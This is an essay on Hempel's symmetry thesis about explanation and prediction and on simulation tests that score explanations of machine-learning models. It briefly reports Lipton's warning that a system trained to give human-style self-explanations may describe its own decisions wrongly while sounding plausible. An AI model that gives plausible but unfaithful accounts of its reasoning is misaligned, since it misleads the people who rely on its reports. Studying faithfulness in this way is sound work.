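# Does explaining a model mean being able to predict it? Hempel's symmetry thesis and simulation tests of interpretability

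## Hempel's thesis and the idea of a simulation test

The German-born philosopher Carl Hempel (1905–1997) proposed the symmetry thesis about scientific explanation in the middle of the twentieth century. It holds that explaining an event and predicting it take the same kind of argument, so anyone who can adequately explain why something happened could have predicted it, given the same information beforehand. A simulation test is a method from artificial intelligence (AI) research. Researchers give a person or a second AI model an explanation of how some model behaves, then ask them to predict that model's outputs. If the explanation improves the predictions, the researchers count this in its favour. Both the thesis and the test tie the worth of an explanation to what someone could predict with its help.

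### Explanation as a deduction

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) proposes that a good scientific answer to a "why" question is an argument. Its premises, called the explanans, include statements of particular facts (C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ) and general laws (L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ). Its conclusion, the explanandum E, describes the event to be explained. Hempel (1965), in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, named this the deductive-nomological (D-N) model. It is "deductive" because E follows from the premises by logic alone, and "nomological" because the premises must contain a law.

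Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an adequate explanation. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans. The explanans must contain laws, and the derivation must fail without them. The explanans must be testable by experiment or observation, and its sentences must be true.

The condition about laws is the least obvious. "The soap bubbles first expanded and then receded" entails that the bubbles first expanded, but it does not explain why they did. Not every true generalization is a law, either. Hempel imagines that all members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald, but Harry Smith's membership does not explain his baldness. A law must also support claims about cases that never arose. If someone had heated the oxygen in this cylinder at constant pressure, it would have expanded, but nobody supposes that joining the school board would have made a man bald.

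Hempel's best worked example is the seventeenth-century puzzle of why a lift pump can't raise water more than about 34 feet above the surface of a well. The puzzle had intrigued Galileo, and his pupil Torricelli proposed that the earth lies under a "sea of air" that has weight. When the piston rises, no air is left in the barrel to push down on the water, so the air outside presses on the well and forces water up the barrel. The water rises until its own pressure equals that of the air.

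Written out, this is a D-N argument. If we change one of its facts, so that the liquid is mercury instead of water, the same laws yield a conclusion about something Torricelli had not yet examined. The pressure of a column of liquid is proportional to its height and its density, and mercury is about 14 times as dense as water, so a column of mercury should balance the air at 34/14 feet, or a little under two and a half feet.

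| | The pump (explanation) | The mercury column (prediction) |
|---|---|---|
| Particular facts (C) | The air presses as hard as 34 feet of water; no air is left inside the barrel | The air presses as hard as 34 feet of water; no air is left above the mercury; mercury is about 14 times as dense as water |
| General laws (L) | Liquids settle where pressures balance; a column's pressure grows with its height and density | The same |
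| Conclusion (E) | Water rises about 34 feet and no further | Mercury rises about 34/14 feet |

Torricelli did the experiment and found the mercury column at the height his account predicted. The value for the air's pressure had come from the pumps, so a sceptic could have complained that the pump explanation only reproduced the number used to build it. That complaint does not apply to the mercury result, because nobody had used mercury to set the value. The account also predicted that the mercury would stand lower at the top of a mountain than in a valley, because less air lies above the mountain. A few years later Pascal's brother-in-law carried a mercury barometer up the Puy-de-Dôme, measuring the column on the way up and again on the way down, and the readings agreed with the theory.

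### The symmetry thesis and its two halves

The D-N schema does not specify when someone constructs the argument. Hempel and Oppenheim infer that the same argument can explain or predict an event E. It is an explanation if a scientist knows that E has happened and then finds facts and laws from which it follows. It is a prediction if the scientist already has the facts and laws and derives E before it happens. The difference lies only in what the scientist knows first, and they call it "pragmatic". They conclude that an explanation is not fully adequate unless its explanans, if taken into account in time, "could have served as a basis for predicting" the event.

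In 1965 Hempel restated the point as a conditional claim that a D-N explanation is a potential prediction, meaning that someone could have used it to predict the event if they had known its laws and facts early enough. He did not require that anyone could in practice have known them. The thesis also covers only predictions that are arguments. Someone who merely announces that it will rain tomorrow has made a prediction in the everyday sense, but has given no argument whose logical form could be compared with that of an explanation.

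Hempel also calls the symmetry thesis the thesis of structural identity, and he splits it into two claims:

- **First sub-thesis:** every adequate explanation is potentially a prediction.
- **Second sub-thesis:** every adequate prediction is potentially an explanation.

Hempel defends the first sub-thesis without reservation. For D-N explanations he regards it as almost trivially true, since the explanans logically implies the explanandum. He also rests it on a broader principle for all explanations of particular events, that an acceptable answer to why something occurred must contain information showing that it was to be expected, if not with certainty then at least with reasonable probability. This allows for explanations that use statistical laws. For example, penicillin cures a high proportion of streptococcal infections, though not all, so a patient's treatment with it can explain the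 recovery by showing that recovery was very likely.

Hempel and Oppenheim acknowledge that many ordinary explanations fall short of this standard. Someone may say that a car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone, because it includes no law and leaves out most of the relevant conditions. Hempel and Oppenheim keep the standard and class the remark as an incomplete explanation, which someone might or might not be able to complete.

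The second sub-thesis fared worse. The 1948 paper claimed that whatever it established about the logic of explanation would apply to prediction too, and vice versa. By 1965 Hempel had become more careful. He distinguished two questions that people ask with the word "why": why something is the case, and what grounds there are for believing it. He argued that a good answer to the first also supplies grounds for belief, but that grounds for believing something need not explain it.

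Gunners in Galileo's day knew from experience that a cannon shoots farthest at an elevation of 45 degrees, so they could have forecast the best angle for the next shot. Galileo deduced the angle from his laws of motion, and in his dialogue the character Sagredo remarks that understanding why this happens far outweighs learning it from others or even from repeated trials. Hempel quotes the example for another purpose, but on his account Galileo differs from the gunners in having the laws. An explanation needs general principles that connect the facts to the event, while a forecast perhaps does not. Hempel was unsure about forecasts because, on some theories of probability, even a forecast from past records relies on an unstated statistical law. He therefore left the second sub-thesis as "an open question".

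According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*, the symmetry thesis was the most controversial part of his work. The entry reports that philosophers generally accepted that explanations are potential predictions, but disputed that predictions are potential explanations. However, several of the critics Hempel answers in 1965 also rejected the first claim.

### Two meanings of "simulatability"

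Machine learning has revived the question of what makes a good explanation, now as a practical problem. A machine learning model learns from examples how to turn inputs into outputs, and the result is often a mass of numbers that tells a person very little. Researchers have devised many methods for explaining such models, and they need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that the field mostly relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". One measurable alternative is simulatability, a word that researchers use in two senses. For both senses, "task model" here means the model being explained and predicted, and "predictor" means whoever predicts it.

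In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) uses "simulatability" for the strictest kind of transparency. A model is simulatable in his sense if a person can contemplate the whole of it at once, meaning that they could take the input and the model's parameters and, in a reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. This depends more on the model's size than on its type. Lipton therefore rejects the common view that linear models (which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results) and decision trees (which reach an output through a chain of yes-or-no questions) are interpretable by nature. A linear model with thousands of inputs or a very deep tree may be harder to take in than a compact neural network. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks that human limits leave little room for its meaning to vary. *Interpretable ML Under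 the Microscope* (2026) still uses his definition and accordingly limits the depth of the decision trees that it counts as simulatable.

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe experiments in which people see an explanation and must then work out what the model will do. They do not use the word "simulatability", but later researchers applied it to their proposal. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. *Proto-lm* (2023), a paper about making language models easier to interpret, also credits the notion to Doshi-Velez and Kim, and measures it as the percentage of the model's outputs that human annotators replicate.

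Someone who can carry out every calculation in a model can predict its output, but a person who predicts it correctly may not know the calculations and may have learned how the model behaves from a good explanation or from watching it. Lipton's simulatability is a property of the model alone, whereas the predictive kind also depends on who is predicting and what they have seen. From here on, simulatability means how well a predictor can forecast the task model's outputs. Only this sense is a plausible test of explanations of large neural networks, because nobody could step through their calculations by hand.

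Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend prediction tasks partly because they are practical. The most direct way to evaluate an explanation is to see whether it helps experts at their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses, but these studies take a great deal of time and effort. A researcher can instead score explanations by a formula, such as how few features they mention, without involving any people, but the scores are useful only if the formula tracks what people understand. Prediction tasks still involve a person trying to understand a model, but lay people can do them and they don't require a particular application.

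### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Suppose a bank uses a task model to approve or refuse loans. The model receives each applicant's yearly income, number of late payments, and debt as a percentage of income. According to an explanation of the model, every $10,000 of income adds 2 points, every late payment subtracts 3, every 10 percentage points of debt subtracts 1, and the model approves anyone whose total is above zero.

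In forward simulation, the predictor receives an input and must say what the model will output. Here the input might be an applicant who earns $40,000, has made two late payments and has debts of 30 per cent. Using the explanation, the predictor can work out 8 − 6 − 3 = −1 and answer "refuse". *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) describes forward simulation from this type of explanation as multiplying the inputs by their scores and adding up the products. The predictor has to name the model's decision, not the correct one, so if the model refuses an applicant who would have repaid the loan, "refuse" is still the right answer. The test is only meaningful if the explanation does not simply state the model's decision.

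In counterfactual simulation, the predictor sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the output for a changed input. For example, the predictor learns that the model refused the applicant above, reads the weights, and is asked what the model would have done if the applicant had made one late payment instead of two. The total would be 8 − 3 − 3 = 2, so the answer is "approve".

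This version of the task comes from Hase and Bansal. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed the reverse, in which the predictor must find a change that would produce a desired output, such as a change to the refused applicant's details that would get them the loan. Hase and Bansal reversed the task because it is easier at scale to ask people for predictions than to ask them to invent changes. To their knowledge, nobody had measured counterfactual simulatability for machine learning models before.

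### The kinds of explanation under test

The loan weights are a form of feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. LIME, a well-known method of this type, gets its scores by fitting a simple linear model to the task model's outputs on inputs close to the one being explained. Such scores are local, so the weights that explain one applicant's result may mislead about a very different applicant. Lipton makes the same point about image classifiers, where changing a single pixel can produce a quite different map of which regions matter.

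Rules state conditions under which the model will very probably give the same output again. The Anchor method finds them automatically, and for the bank it might return "refuse if there are more than three late payments". Prototypes are example cases that resemble the input, much as a doctor might defend a treatment by pointing to earlier patients. Hase and Bansal's prototype model gives each input the class of its closest prototype, so similarity to the prototypes determines its decision.

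Concepts are units of meaning larger than the raw input. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the examples of "chair" for a collection of pixels and "neurological disorder" for a group of diseases. An explanation of the bank's model might use the concept "financial strain" when the data include only payments and debts.

Finally, self-explanations are a language model's own accounts, in words, of why it gave an answer. They most resemble the way people justify themselves, and Lipton observes that people may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another. He warned in 2016 that a system trained to produce the explanations people would give may describe its decisions wrongly, however plausible it sounds. Researchers therefore distinguish an explanation's faithfulness (how far it reflects the process that produced the output) from its plausibility (how convincing people find it).

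## Counterexamples from the philosophy of science

Philosophers published very little criticism of Hempel and Oppenheim's paper in its first ten years. That changed in about 1958, as Wesley Salmon recounts in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, part of his history of theories of explanation. Some of the new critics, including Michael Scriven, Norwood Russell Hanson and Stephen Toulmin, were influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein and paid close attention to how people ordinarily use the word "explain". For example, someone may explain a burst car radiator by saying that the temperature fell to 10°F overnight and the radiator had no antifreeze. This explanation mentions no law, and Scriven held that it was complete without one.

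These critics also described good explanations that nobody could have used to make a prediction, which would refute the first sub-thesis. Other philosophers, several of them closer to Hempel's outlook, described good predictions that explain nothing, which would refute the second.

### Paresis and the sweepstakes ticket

Paresis is a late form of syphilis that develops only in people who have gone through the earlier stages untreated. Scriven argued that a patient's untreated syphilis is therefore enough to explain his paresis. However, only about a quarter of people with latent untreated syphilis develop paresis, so a doctor who knew beforehand only that the patient had the infection should have predicted that he would not develop it.

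Hempel denied that the infection alone explains the paresis. He noted that only people who hold a ticket can win first prize in the Irish sweepstakes, but nobody would explain a man's win by pointing out that he had bought a ticket. Hempel concluded that a necessary condition for an event does not, in general, explain it. He gave a similar answer to a critic who said that pneumonia can explain a death although it is usually not fatal. Pneumonia alone does not account for the death, because most patients recover. An explanation that adds that the patient was old and weak and had a very severe case may well account for it, but anyone who knew those facts could have predicted the death with the same probability.

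The sweepstakes comparison does not settle the disagreement between Hempel and Scriven, because whether the ticket explains the win depends on the question. The ticket helps to explain why this man won and his brother, who never bought one, did not, but it does not explain why he won when thousands of other ticket holders lost. Similarly, syphilis explains why this patient has paresis and his healthy neighbour does not, but not why he has it when most other people with syphilis never develop it. Hempel's reply succeeds only if an explanation must answer the second kind of question. He believed that it must, because he required an explanation to give good grounds for expecting the event, but Scriven rejected that requirement.

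### Evolution

Toulmin pointed out that no scientist has ever used Darwin's theory to predict a new species, let alone confirmed such a prediction, yet many competent scientists think the theory has great explanatory power. Scriven made a similar argument.

In reply, Hempel distinguishes the story of evolution from the theory of mutation and natural selection. The story might include the fact that dinosaurs appeared at one stage and died out at another, but this is only a chronicle and explains neither event. The theory has explanatory force, but it cannot account for the dinosaurs' extinction without many added hypotheses about their environment and the species they competed with. If biologists had hypotheses specific enough to make the extinction probable, anyone with the same information at the time could have predicted it with the same probability. Hempel thinks Toulmin's argument is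 persuasive because people mistake the story for an explanation and overestimate how much of the detail the theory can account for.

The reply is consistent, but it saves the first sub-thesis by lowering the estimate of how much biologists have explained. Someone who already accepts Hempel's standard will find this reasonable, since a theory may explain why species change in general without explaining why a given species appeared. But anyone who thinks biologists have explained particular episodes in the history of life will see it as a reason to doubt the standard.

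### The jealous husband and the fallen bridge

In another of Scriven's examples, a man kills his wife, knowing she has been unfaithful, and we explain the killing by his intense jealousy. People might have known beforehand that he was jealous, but they could learn that his jealousy was strong enough to drive him to murder only from the fact that he committed it. In a similar example, engineers attribute a bridge's collapse to metal fatigue. Only an excessive load, external damage or metal fatigue could have caused the collapse, and the engineers rule out the first two and find signs of fatigue. They can then infer from the collapse that the fatigue was severe enough to cause it.

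Hempel replies to both cases that the first sub-thesis is a conditional. In Scriven's cases nobody knew all the facts early enough, so the "if" clause is false, but this does not make the conditional false. The cases also do not show that logic or the laws of nature prevent anyone from knowing the crucial fact in advance, since the obstacle may only be the present state of knowledge or technology.

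This works well for the bridge. Fatigue consists of cracks, and an inspector with the right instruments could have measured them the day before and worked out what load the bridge would bear. It works less well for the murder, because "strong enough to drive him to murder" describes the jealousy only by its result. Anyone who knew this premise in advance would in effect have known that he was going to kill her, so the conditional is true but trivial. To make it informative, Hempel would need a way to measure jealousy apart from what it leads people to do, and a law connecting that measurement with murder.

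### Self-evidencing explanations

Scriven's cases led Hempel to identify explanations he called self-evidencing, in which the occurrence of the event is an indispensable part of the only available evidence for one of the premises. For example, the explanation of why soap bubbles grew from under the hot glasses assumes that a film of soap had formed between the plate and the rims, and practically the only evidence for the film is that bubbles came out. Similarly, astronomers explain dark lines in a star's spectrum by the hydrogen, helium or calcium in its atmosphere, and they may have no evidence for these elements apart from the lines.

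Hempel argues that such explanations are not circular. Someone who asks why the lines are there already accepts that they are, so the explanation does not need to prove it. It would be circular to use the elements to prove that the lines exist and then cite the lines as proof of the elements. The lines are evidence for one of the premises, but the statement that they exist is not itself a premise. This evidence can be very strong, as when established theory implies that these lines occur only if the star contains these elements.

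Hempel then uses this idea to reconsider cases like paresis. Doctors attribute some skin cancers to intense ultraviolet radiation, though such radiation very often does not lead to cancer. Knowing that someone received it is therefore not enough to predict cancer. Hempel suggests that the explanation has an unstated premise, C₂:

- **C₁:** This person received strong ultraviolet radiation.
- **C₂:** This person is radiation-sensitive.
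- **L:** Radiation-sensitive people develop skin cancer when they receive strong ultraviolet radiation.
- **E:** This person developed skin cancer.

Before the event, a forecaster knows only C₁. After it, a doctor knows C₁ and E, which together support C₂, and from C₁, C₂ and L the doctor can deduce E. Anyone who had known C₂ in advance could have used the same argument to predict the cancer. Nobody can know C₂ in advance as long as the only test for sensitivity is to irradiate people and see whether they develop cancer, but Hempel notes that somebody might find an independent test.

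His reply depends on that possibility. If "radiation-sensitive" only means "develops cancer after strong radiation", then L is true by definition and the argument contains no empirical law, which violates one of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions. If sensitivity is something doctors could detect separately, such as a fault in how cells repair damage, the explanation is good and the first sub-thesis holds for it. The same reply works for paresis only if a similar hidden difference separates the quarter of patients who develop it from the rest. Hempel gives a reason to look for such a difference but doesn't prove that it exists.

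The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum also defended the symmetry thesis against Scriven. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Thesis of the Symmetry* (1980), a doctoral dissertation at the University of British Columbia, Grünbaum took the thesis to concern what follows logically from what, and did not take it to imply that explainers and forecasters are equally well placed to know that an event occurs. Engineers who see the wreckage know that the bridge fell, while a forecaster has no such evidence and must rely on the premises alone. On Grünbaum's reading, this difference is no objection, because the premises support the conclusion equally well in both cases. This is a good answer to the bridge example, but it does not help with paresis if the full set of relevant facts still makes the disease unlikely.

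### Can anyone explain an improbable event?

Hanson proposed a counterexample from quantum theory, which does not allow anyone to predict when a particular radioactive atom will emit a beta particle (a fast electron). He claimed that physicists can still explain the emission completely once it has happened. Hempel replied that the laws of radioactive decay are statistical, so they permit only probabilistic predictions and only probabilistic explanations. If the explanation seems complete afterwards because it includes the fact that the particle was emitted, it is circular. This is a strong reply, since Hanson did not say what the later explanation adds to the earlier forecast, but it leaves open whether a probabilistic explanation must make the event likely.

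Hempel thought that an adequate explanation must also be a potential prediction, and his rules for statistical explanation reflect this. In his penicillin example, most treated patients recover, but patients with a resistant strain very rarely do. Both statistics can be true, so compatible premises can strongly support opposite conclusions about the same patient, which cannot happen with valid deductive arguments. Hempel therefore required a statistical explanation to use the most specific relevant class to which current knowledge assigns the case. Forecasts should follow the same rule, so he concluded that an acceptable statistical explanation is also an acceptable potential prediction for anyone with the same knowledge.

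Hempel was aware that his account has an odd consequence. Ten flips of a fair coin can produce 1,024 different sequences of heads and tails, each with a probability of 1/1,024. After the flips, one sequence has occurred and 1,023 have not. On Hempel's account, the fairness of the coin explains each of these 1,023 non-occurrences, since each had a probability of 1,023/1,024. But it does not explain all of them together, because together they are equivalent to the occurrence of the remaining sequence, which had a probability of only 1/1,024. Hempel regarded this as an unavoidable feature of statistical explanation. A critic could take it as evidence that high probability is the wrong requirement, because the fair coin seems to account for all the outcomes in the same way.

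Salmon criticized Hempel's account in a paper he presented in 1963, arguing that high probability is neither sufficient nor necessary for an explanation. Suppose someone explains a man's recovery from a cold within a week by saying that he took vitamin C, and that almost all colds clear up within a week after people take it. This makes the recovery highly probable but doesn't explain it, because almost all colds clear up within a week anyway. Now suppose a type of psychotherapy relieves a symptom in a fairly small proportion of patients, but in significantly more than would recover without it. The therapy is then at least part of the explanation when a patient recovers, even though recovery was improbable.

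Salmon holds that the facts in an explanation must change the probability of the event. A factor A is relevant to an outcome B if P(B | A), the probability of B given A, differs from P(B). These probabilities are equal for vitamin C and colds but differ greatly for syphilis and paresis, since the risk of paresis is about 25 per cent with untreated latent syphilis and much lower in the general population. Salmon therefore finds Scriven's paresis example convincing, and he thinks that explanations in evolutionary biology also cite factors that change probabilities without making the outcome likely.

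Salmon's view still connects explanation with prediction, though less tightly than Hempel's. Suppose a thousand people have untreated latent syphilis and another thousand have never had the disease. About 250 of the infected people will develop paresis, and none of the others will. A forecaster who must answer "yes" or "no" for each person does best by always answering "no", which will be right about 1,750 times out of 2,000. Learning who has syphilis will not change any of these answers. But a forecaster who may state probabilities can use the information to replace a 12.5 per cent risk for everyone with 25 per cent for the infected group and zero for the other. An explanation may thus provide information about an event without improving the score on a test that counts only right and wrong answers.

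A weakness of relevance is that it runs in both directions. If syphilis raises the probability of paresis, then paresis also raises the probability of syphilis, but paresis does not explain the infection. The main objections to the second sub-thesis rely on the fact that explanation runs in only one direction.

### Forecasts that explain nothing

Koplik spots are small whitish spots that appear inside the cheeks early in measles. Suppose it is a law that the later symptoms always follow them. A doctor who sees the spots can then use a D-N argument to deduce that the patient will develop a high fever. But the spots do not explain why the patient develops a fever.

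Hempel doubts that the generalization is a law. If someone injected a little measles virus into the cheek, perhaps the spots would appear without the full disease. Such exceptions would be extremely rare, so the spots would remain a reliable sign of measles but could not support a D-N explanation. He may well be right about measles, but his suggestion is plausible only because we already think the virus causes both the spots and the fever. Hempel therefore relies on a judgement about causes to find the flaw in the supposed law, although his model doesn't mention causes.

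The barometer is a more famous case. When the reading on a working barometer drops sharply, a storm is likely to follow, and Salmon assumes for the sake of argument that this is a law. Falling atmospheric pressure causes both the drop and the storm, so the barometer predicts the storm without explaining it. Hempel's reply about measles would work here too, because the generalization is not strictly a law. If someone pumped some of the air out of a chamber containing a barometer, the reading would drop but no storm would follow.

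Long before Newton, sailors could predict high water from the position and phase of the moon, though nobody could move the moon to test whether the correspondence would break down. Salmon concludes that the sailors could have constructed D-N arguments about the tides, but that nobody could explain the tides until Newton provided the causal connection. Unlike a barometer, which does not cause the storm it helps to predict, the moon does cause the tides. The sailors still had no explanation because they did not know how the moon acted on the sea.

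### The pendulum and the flagpole

Other objections begin with a genuine law and use it backwards. The time *t* that a simple pendulum takes to complete one full swing depends on its length *l* and the acceleration of free fall *g*:

t = 2π√(l/g)

If the pendulum is 100 centimetres long and *g* is about 981 centimetres per second squared, the law *t* = 2π√(*l*/*g*) implies that its period *t* is about two seconds. This deduction seems to explain the period. But the law also implies that *l* = *gt*²/4π², so someone who has timed the swing can deduce that the pendulum is about 100 centimetres long. Both deductions fit the D-N model, although the period does not seem to explain the length.

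The flagpole example comes from Sylvain Bromberger. In *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962), Hempel describes a flagpole that spans an angle of 45 degrees when seen from a point on the ground 80 feet away. Geometry implies that the pole is 80 feet high, but this does not explain why it has that height. To explain the height, one would have to say how the pole came to be that high or what purpose its builders had in mind. In a better-known version, the sun is at 45 degrees and the observer deduces the height from the pole's 80-foot shadow.

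Hempel rejects an obvious explanation of the difference, that people can change a pendulum's length at will and so control its period, but seemingly cannot do the reverse. He replies that people can also change the period at will, by changing the length, and that in a fixed location nobody can change one without changing the other. He says the same about the flagpole and the angle, and concludes that common sense provides no clear rule for deciding which of these deductions are explanations.

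His reply overlooks the direction of causation. Shortening the string makes the pendulum swing faster, but nobody can shorten the string by first making the pendulum swing faster. Similarly, sawing ten feet off the pole shortens the shadow, but removing the shadow by shining a lamp on the ground does not change the pole. The pole's height causes the shadow's length and not the other way round, even though each can be deduced from the other.

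Bromberger proposed a remedy that does not mention causes. As Salmon explains it, people ask "why?" when something departs from a general rule, and a correct answer uses a true law with an "unless" clause that accounts for the departure. A pendulum's length can explain its swing because, under given gravity, no pendulum has a swing of time *t* unless its length is *l*. The swing can't explain the length, since a pendulum of length *l* may be hanging still, which makes it false that no pendulum has that length unless it swings with time *t*. The remedy handles this case correctly, but Salmon reports that Paul Teller later showed that it fails even for some of the cases it was supposed to cover.

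Deducing an event from later conditions raises a similar difficulty. An astronomer can deduce a lunar eclipse from the positions of the sun, earth and moon a week after it just as well as from their positions a week before, but most people would accept only the earlier positions as an explanation. Hempel declined to make it a rule that explanations must rely on earlier conditions. His example was a beam of light, which takes the quickest path between two points, so we can deduce where it passed using where it later arrived. He saw no clear reason to deny that this could be an explanation.

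### Irrelevant premises and predictions without laws

Even an argument that starts from earlier facts may explain nothing. In one of Salmon's examples, someone casts a spell on table salt, and the salt then dissolves in water. All salt treated this way dissolves in water, so the argument has the D-N form and its prediction is always correct. In another, a man explains that he has not become pregnant because he regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills. But salt dissolves without a spell, and men don't become pregnant whether or not they take the pills. Salmon notes that technical changes to the D-N model can exclude these arguments, but the examples still show that a perfectly accurate prediction may rest on a premise that makes no difference to the outcome.

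Israel Scheffler raised a different objection in 1957. *The First Decade (1948-57)*, by Salmon, identifies his article as the only major critical one of those years. Scheffler argued that scientists can predict from a finite set of data without any law. Experimenters might heat many samples of metal, find that the electrical resistance rises every time, and reasonably expect the next sample to behave the same way. If it does, their records do not explain why. In Salmon's everyday example, someone who has eaten many tasteless figs from one tree can predict that the next will be tasteless too.

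Cases like these left Hempel undecided about the second sub-thesis. On the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory of probability, the data alone give the next result a probability, without any law. On other theories, the prediction is sound only if the samples form a random experiment with stable statistical properties. That assumption amounts to a statistical law, so the prediction would be an incomplete explanation.

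Even if the forecaster relies on a hidden generalization, that generalization may not explain anything. "All the figs on this tree are tasteless" would justify the warning, but it only extends the observation to the rest of the crop. Fuller et al. (2015) point out in *Prediction in epidemiology and medicine* that the fact that most smokers in a study did not have a stroke may help us predict that Sam, a smoker, will not have one, but it does not explain why he will not.

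### Predictive models in neuroscience

The dispute returned in the philosophy of neuroscience. In 2011 David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued that a mathematical model may describe and predict what a nervous system does without explaining it. One of their cases concerns a simple experiment. If someone wags both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speeds up, the fingers will suddenly switch to moving in mirror image. A model by Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz predicts the switch. It describes the fingers by a single quantity, the relative phase φ, which is 0 for mirror-image movement and π for parallel movement:

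dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Suppose the fingers drift from the parallel pattern by a small amount ε. The equation is then approximately dε/dt = (a − 4b)ε, so the drift dies away when b/a is above 1/4 and grows when it is below. The model assumes that b/a falls as the fingers move faster, so the parallel pattern breaks down once the ratio drops below 1/4. The mirror-image pattern is stable at every speed, which is why people do not switch back.

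Kaplan and Craver accept that the model predicts well but deny that it explains the switch, because φ, *a* and *b* do not stand for muscles, nerve cells or any other parts of the body that produce the movement. On their view, the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to components or activities of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations between them must correspond to causal relations. Some supporters of such models reply that the models do explain the behaviour, much as Hempel described, by bringing it under a general law. The finger model is harder to dismiss than the barometer, because it predicts both that the behaviour will occur and how it changes with speed. But its predictions do not show which parts of the nervous system to study, or what would happen if one of them failed.

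### What philosophers still defend

Salmon distinguishes a narrow symmetry thesis, which covers only D-N explanations, from a broad one, which also covers statistical explanations. Like Hempel, he regards the narrow form of the first sub-thesis as trivial, so that no counterexample to it is possible. It needs one adjustment, which Hempel acknowledged in 1962 after Bromberger pointed out the problem. When every premise concerns the same moment as the event, as when a pendulum's length explains its period, nobody can use the premises to predict the event beforehand. Salmon therefore lets "prediction" mean any inference from the known to the unknown. In this sense, someone who has measured the pendulum's length but not yet timed its swing can predict its period.

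The broad form of the symmetry thesis is still disputed. *A Critical Analysis of the Thesis of the Symmetry* defends it and rejects both paresis and evolution as counterexamples, though it formulates the symmetry differently for statistical explanations. Anyone who agrees with Salmon that improbable events can be explained must reject the broad form.

The second sub-thesis has fewer defenders. Suchting's *Deductive Explanation and Prediction Revisited* (1967) reformulated the symmetry thesis for deductive arguments to avoid some of the criticisms. The 1980 dissertation went further and defended the second sub-thesis against the barometer counterexample, arguing that it loses its force once we properly understand the explanatory power of "indicator laws", which connect a sign with what it indicates. Salmon thinks the barometer and the tides refute the second sub-thesis even in its narrow form.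 The sub-thesis is easier to defend if the prediction must come from the event's causes, but then the causes make the argument explanatory, and Hempel wanted a model of explanation that did not depend on causes.

Heather Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), connects explanation to prediction without reviving the symmetry thesis. She observes that philosophers of explanation had largely ignored prediction for forty years, and argues that their theories were poorer for it. She proposes understanding an explanation as a cognitive tool that helps people generate new predictions. Hempel asked whether an explanation could have predicted the event it explains, which a D-N argument does automatically, whereas Douglas's proposal concerns events that nobody has yet examined. By this standard, Torricelli's explanation of the water pump showed its value when he used it to work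 out how high a column of mercury would stand.

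## What a simulation test assumes and what it is said to show

A simulation test applies something like Douglas's standard to explanations of AI models, but it produces only a score. To judge an explanation from that score, researchers need further assumptions, including the two halves of the symmetry thesis.

### From a score to a verdict

Suppose people predict the bank model's decisions on a set of applicants and get 60 per cent right. They then read explanations of some of the model's other decisions, predict again and get 75 per cent right. The simulatability gain is 15 percentage points. If nothing else changed between the two rounds, the researchers can conclude that the explanations caused the improvement, and therefore contained information about how the model behaves. To call the explanations good, the researchers must also assume that whatever helps people predict the model's decisions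 helps to explain those decisions.

If accuracy had stayed at 60 per cent, the researchers would conclude that the readers had learned nothing useful, and so that the explanations contained nothing useful and were not good. This assumes that a good explanation would have improved the readers' predictions.

| | When readers predict no better | When readers predict better |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | An adequate explanation enables prediction (first sub-thesis) | Whatever enables prediction explains (second sub-thesis) |
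| Verdict | The explanation is inadequate | The explanation is adequate |
| Hempel's view of the assumption | He defended it without reservation | He left it open |

The literature contains two inferences, one from successful prediction to understanding and the other from failed prediction to a lack of understanding. Hase and Bansal make the first when they value simulatability because it "indicates that a person understands why a model produces the outputs it does". The title of *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), a paper that proposes evaluating explanation methods with human users, expresses only the second. Someone could accept the second inference and still think that people can predict things they do not understand, as sailors once did with the tides.

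An explanation can help people predict a model's outputs without telling them why it produces those outputs, much as a barometer reading predicts a storm without explaining it. Suppose tenants usually have more debt than homeowners, and someone "explains" the bank's model by stating that it refuses tenants. This statement will help people who know which applicants rent to predict the model's decisions, even though the model never receives that information. Hase and Bansal claim only that prediction is a sign of understanding, which allows for exceptions. But people can often predict a model's outputs without any explanation. Hase and Bansal's participants already predicted about 70 per cent of a model's outputs on data about people's incomes before seeing any explanation, where random guessing would score 50. Measuring the improvement after explanations accounts for this initial ability,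 but it does not show whether the explanations gave participants reasons for the outputs or only more patterns.

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) make a weaker claim in *ALMANACS*, a benchmark in which one language model predicts another's answers. They call simulatability a necessary condition for an explanation to be both faithful and complete, where "complete" means accounting for as much of the model's behaviour as possible. They argue that a totally faithful and complete explanation would by definition allow accurate prediction. This argument is sound, but it applies to the two properties together, so when prediction fails, the explanation lacks at least one of them and the score does not show which. For example, "Two late payments counted against this applicant" may be perfectly faithful and still too incomplete to help anyone predict the next decision.

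### What follows from an explanation and what a reader works out

Hempel's first sub-thesis concerns what follows from an explanation's premises, whether or not anyone derives it, whereas a simulation test measures what particular readers derive in the time they have.

The difference is extreme for neural networks, which compute their outputs through long series of calculations with stored numbers called weights. The philosophers Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argued in 2021 that a full list of a network's weights, together with the input, can provide a D-N explanation of its output. They hold that an explanation is still an explanation however complex it becomes. A person who read millions of weights would predict the next output no better than before, so this explanation would have a gain of zero, though a computer that carried out the calculations would predict every output.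 Mills and colleagues similarly observe that an explanation method that simply copied the model's weights would allow perfect simulation with minimal comprehension.

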